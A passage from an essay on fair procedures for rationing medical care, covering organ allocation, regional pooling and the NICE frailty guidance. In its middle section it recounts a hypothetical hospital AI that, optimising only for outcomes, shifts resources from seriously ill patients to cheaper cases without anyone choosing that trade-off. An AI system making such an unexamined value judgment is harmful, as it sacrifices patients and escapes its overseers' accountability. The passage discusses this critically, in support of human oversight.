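| Revision and appeals | People can challenge decisions, and new evidence can change them | Doctors can request exceptions for individual patients, and the change expires after a year |
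| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other conditions hold | HRSA oversees OPTN, but its officials had also argued for action |

Critics often object that the procedure doesn't determine an answer. Two committees could satisfy all four conditions and choose different weights, and "fair-minded" leaves a lot of room for dispute. Daniels and Sabin could accept that committees will differ, since they proposed the procedure because people who reason well still disagree about how to ration care. The dispute over "fair-minded" is more serious, because a committee that decides which reasons are relevant can dismiss an objection before anyone has weighed it. The people who would lose under a rule therefore need a say in which reasons count.

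In *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated*, their 2019 evidence to a British inquiry, Rune Nyrup, Jess Whittlestone and Stephen Cave argued that AI should not make or substantially contribute to public decisions without human oversight when those decisions rest on controversial value judgments. Reasonable people disagree about such judgments, and voting, consultation and the courts exist partly to produce decisions that the losing side can accept as legitimate. Officials can't answer for a value judgment that they don't know a system has made. The full argument is in the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*.

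Nyrup and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that optimizes only for overall health outcomes. It might move resources from seriously ill patients to people with mild complaints who are cheaper to cure. This would reflect a value judgment that nobody deliberately made, because nobody had specified whether such a trade-off was acceptable. They want designers to disclose a system's goals, the limits on how it may pursue them, and how it trades one value against another.

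This doesn't rule out the lung score, because although a computer applies the weights, people chose them, published them and can change them. A program that learned whom to favour from doctors' past choices would be different, because it would reproduce those doctors' habits, whatever they were.

Nyrup and colleagues go too far in arguing that officials no longer need to know how a system reaches its decisions if they know which values it relies on and can confirm that it respects them. Confirming this often requires knowing how the system works. For example, a system meant to favour patients who will live longest might predict survival from how often people saw a doctor in the past. It would then rank people lower for having had poor access to care, although its stated aim looked fair.

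### How far may communities differ?

Different communities can reasonably choose different weights, just as the two panels that compared aspirin with clopidogrel could reasonably disagree about cost. Since 2012, Israel has given extra priority for transplants to people who registered as organ donors at least three years earlier. Fair-minded people could accept the reason for this rule, since those willing to give seem to have some claim to receive, and the rule may bring in more donors. But some ultra-Orthodox Jews do not regard brain death as death and so refuse to donate on religious grounds. To them, the rule looks like a penalty for their beliefs. Allowing conscientious objectors to keep their priority would address this complaint but would also weaken the incentive, since anyone could claim to object.

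Regions within a country may want to differ too. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models what happens when regions merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. If all patients on the merged list are treated equally, however, regions with plenty of donors may give up so many organs that their own patients do worse than before. Okada proposes adjusting priorities so that no region loses more than a tiny amount. That may be necessary to keep every region in the scheme, but a patient in a region with few donors could fairly ask why her address should affect her chances. US regulations prohibit basing allocation on where a candidate lives.

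Majorities can easily overlook the people a rule harms, even when they aren't hostile to them. In March 2020, as hospitals prepared for COVID-19, NICE advised doctors in England to use a frailty scale when deciding who might benefit from intensive care. The scale, designed for older people, rates people who need help with washing and dressing as frail. Disability groups pointed out that a healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability could score badly for reasons unrelated to survival. NICE changed the guidance within days.

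That correction was possible because the guidance was public, organised groups could read it, and discrimination law gave their complaint some force whatever the majority thought. A small or scattered group may have no organisation, so a health service should also look for harm itself. OPTN plans to track transplants and deaths under the new lung score by blood type, height, age and region, among other things. Some of these groups are small, and one of the registry's experts warned that a rise in deaths might take a long time to show up in the statistics.

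Patients also need protection from rules that outlast the shortage they were made for. If a community gives younger people priority for intensive care during an epidemic, an 80-year-old may lose a bed to a younger patient. Once there are empty beds, the rule gives the hospital no reason to refuse her.
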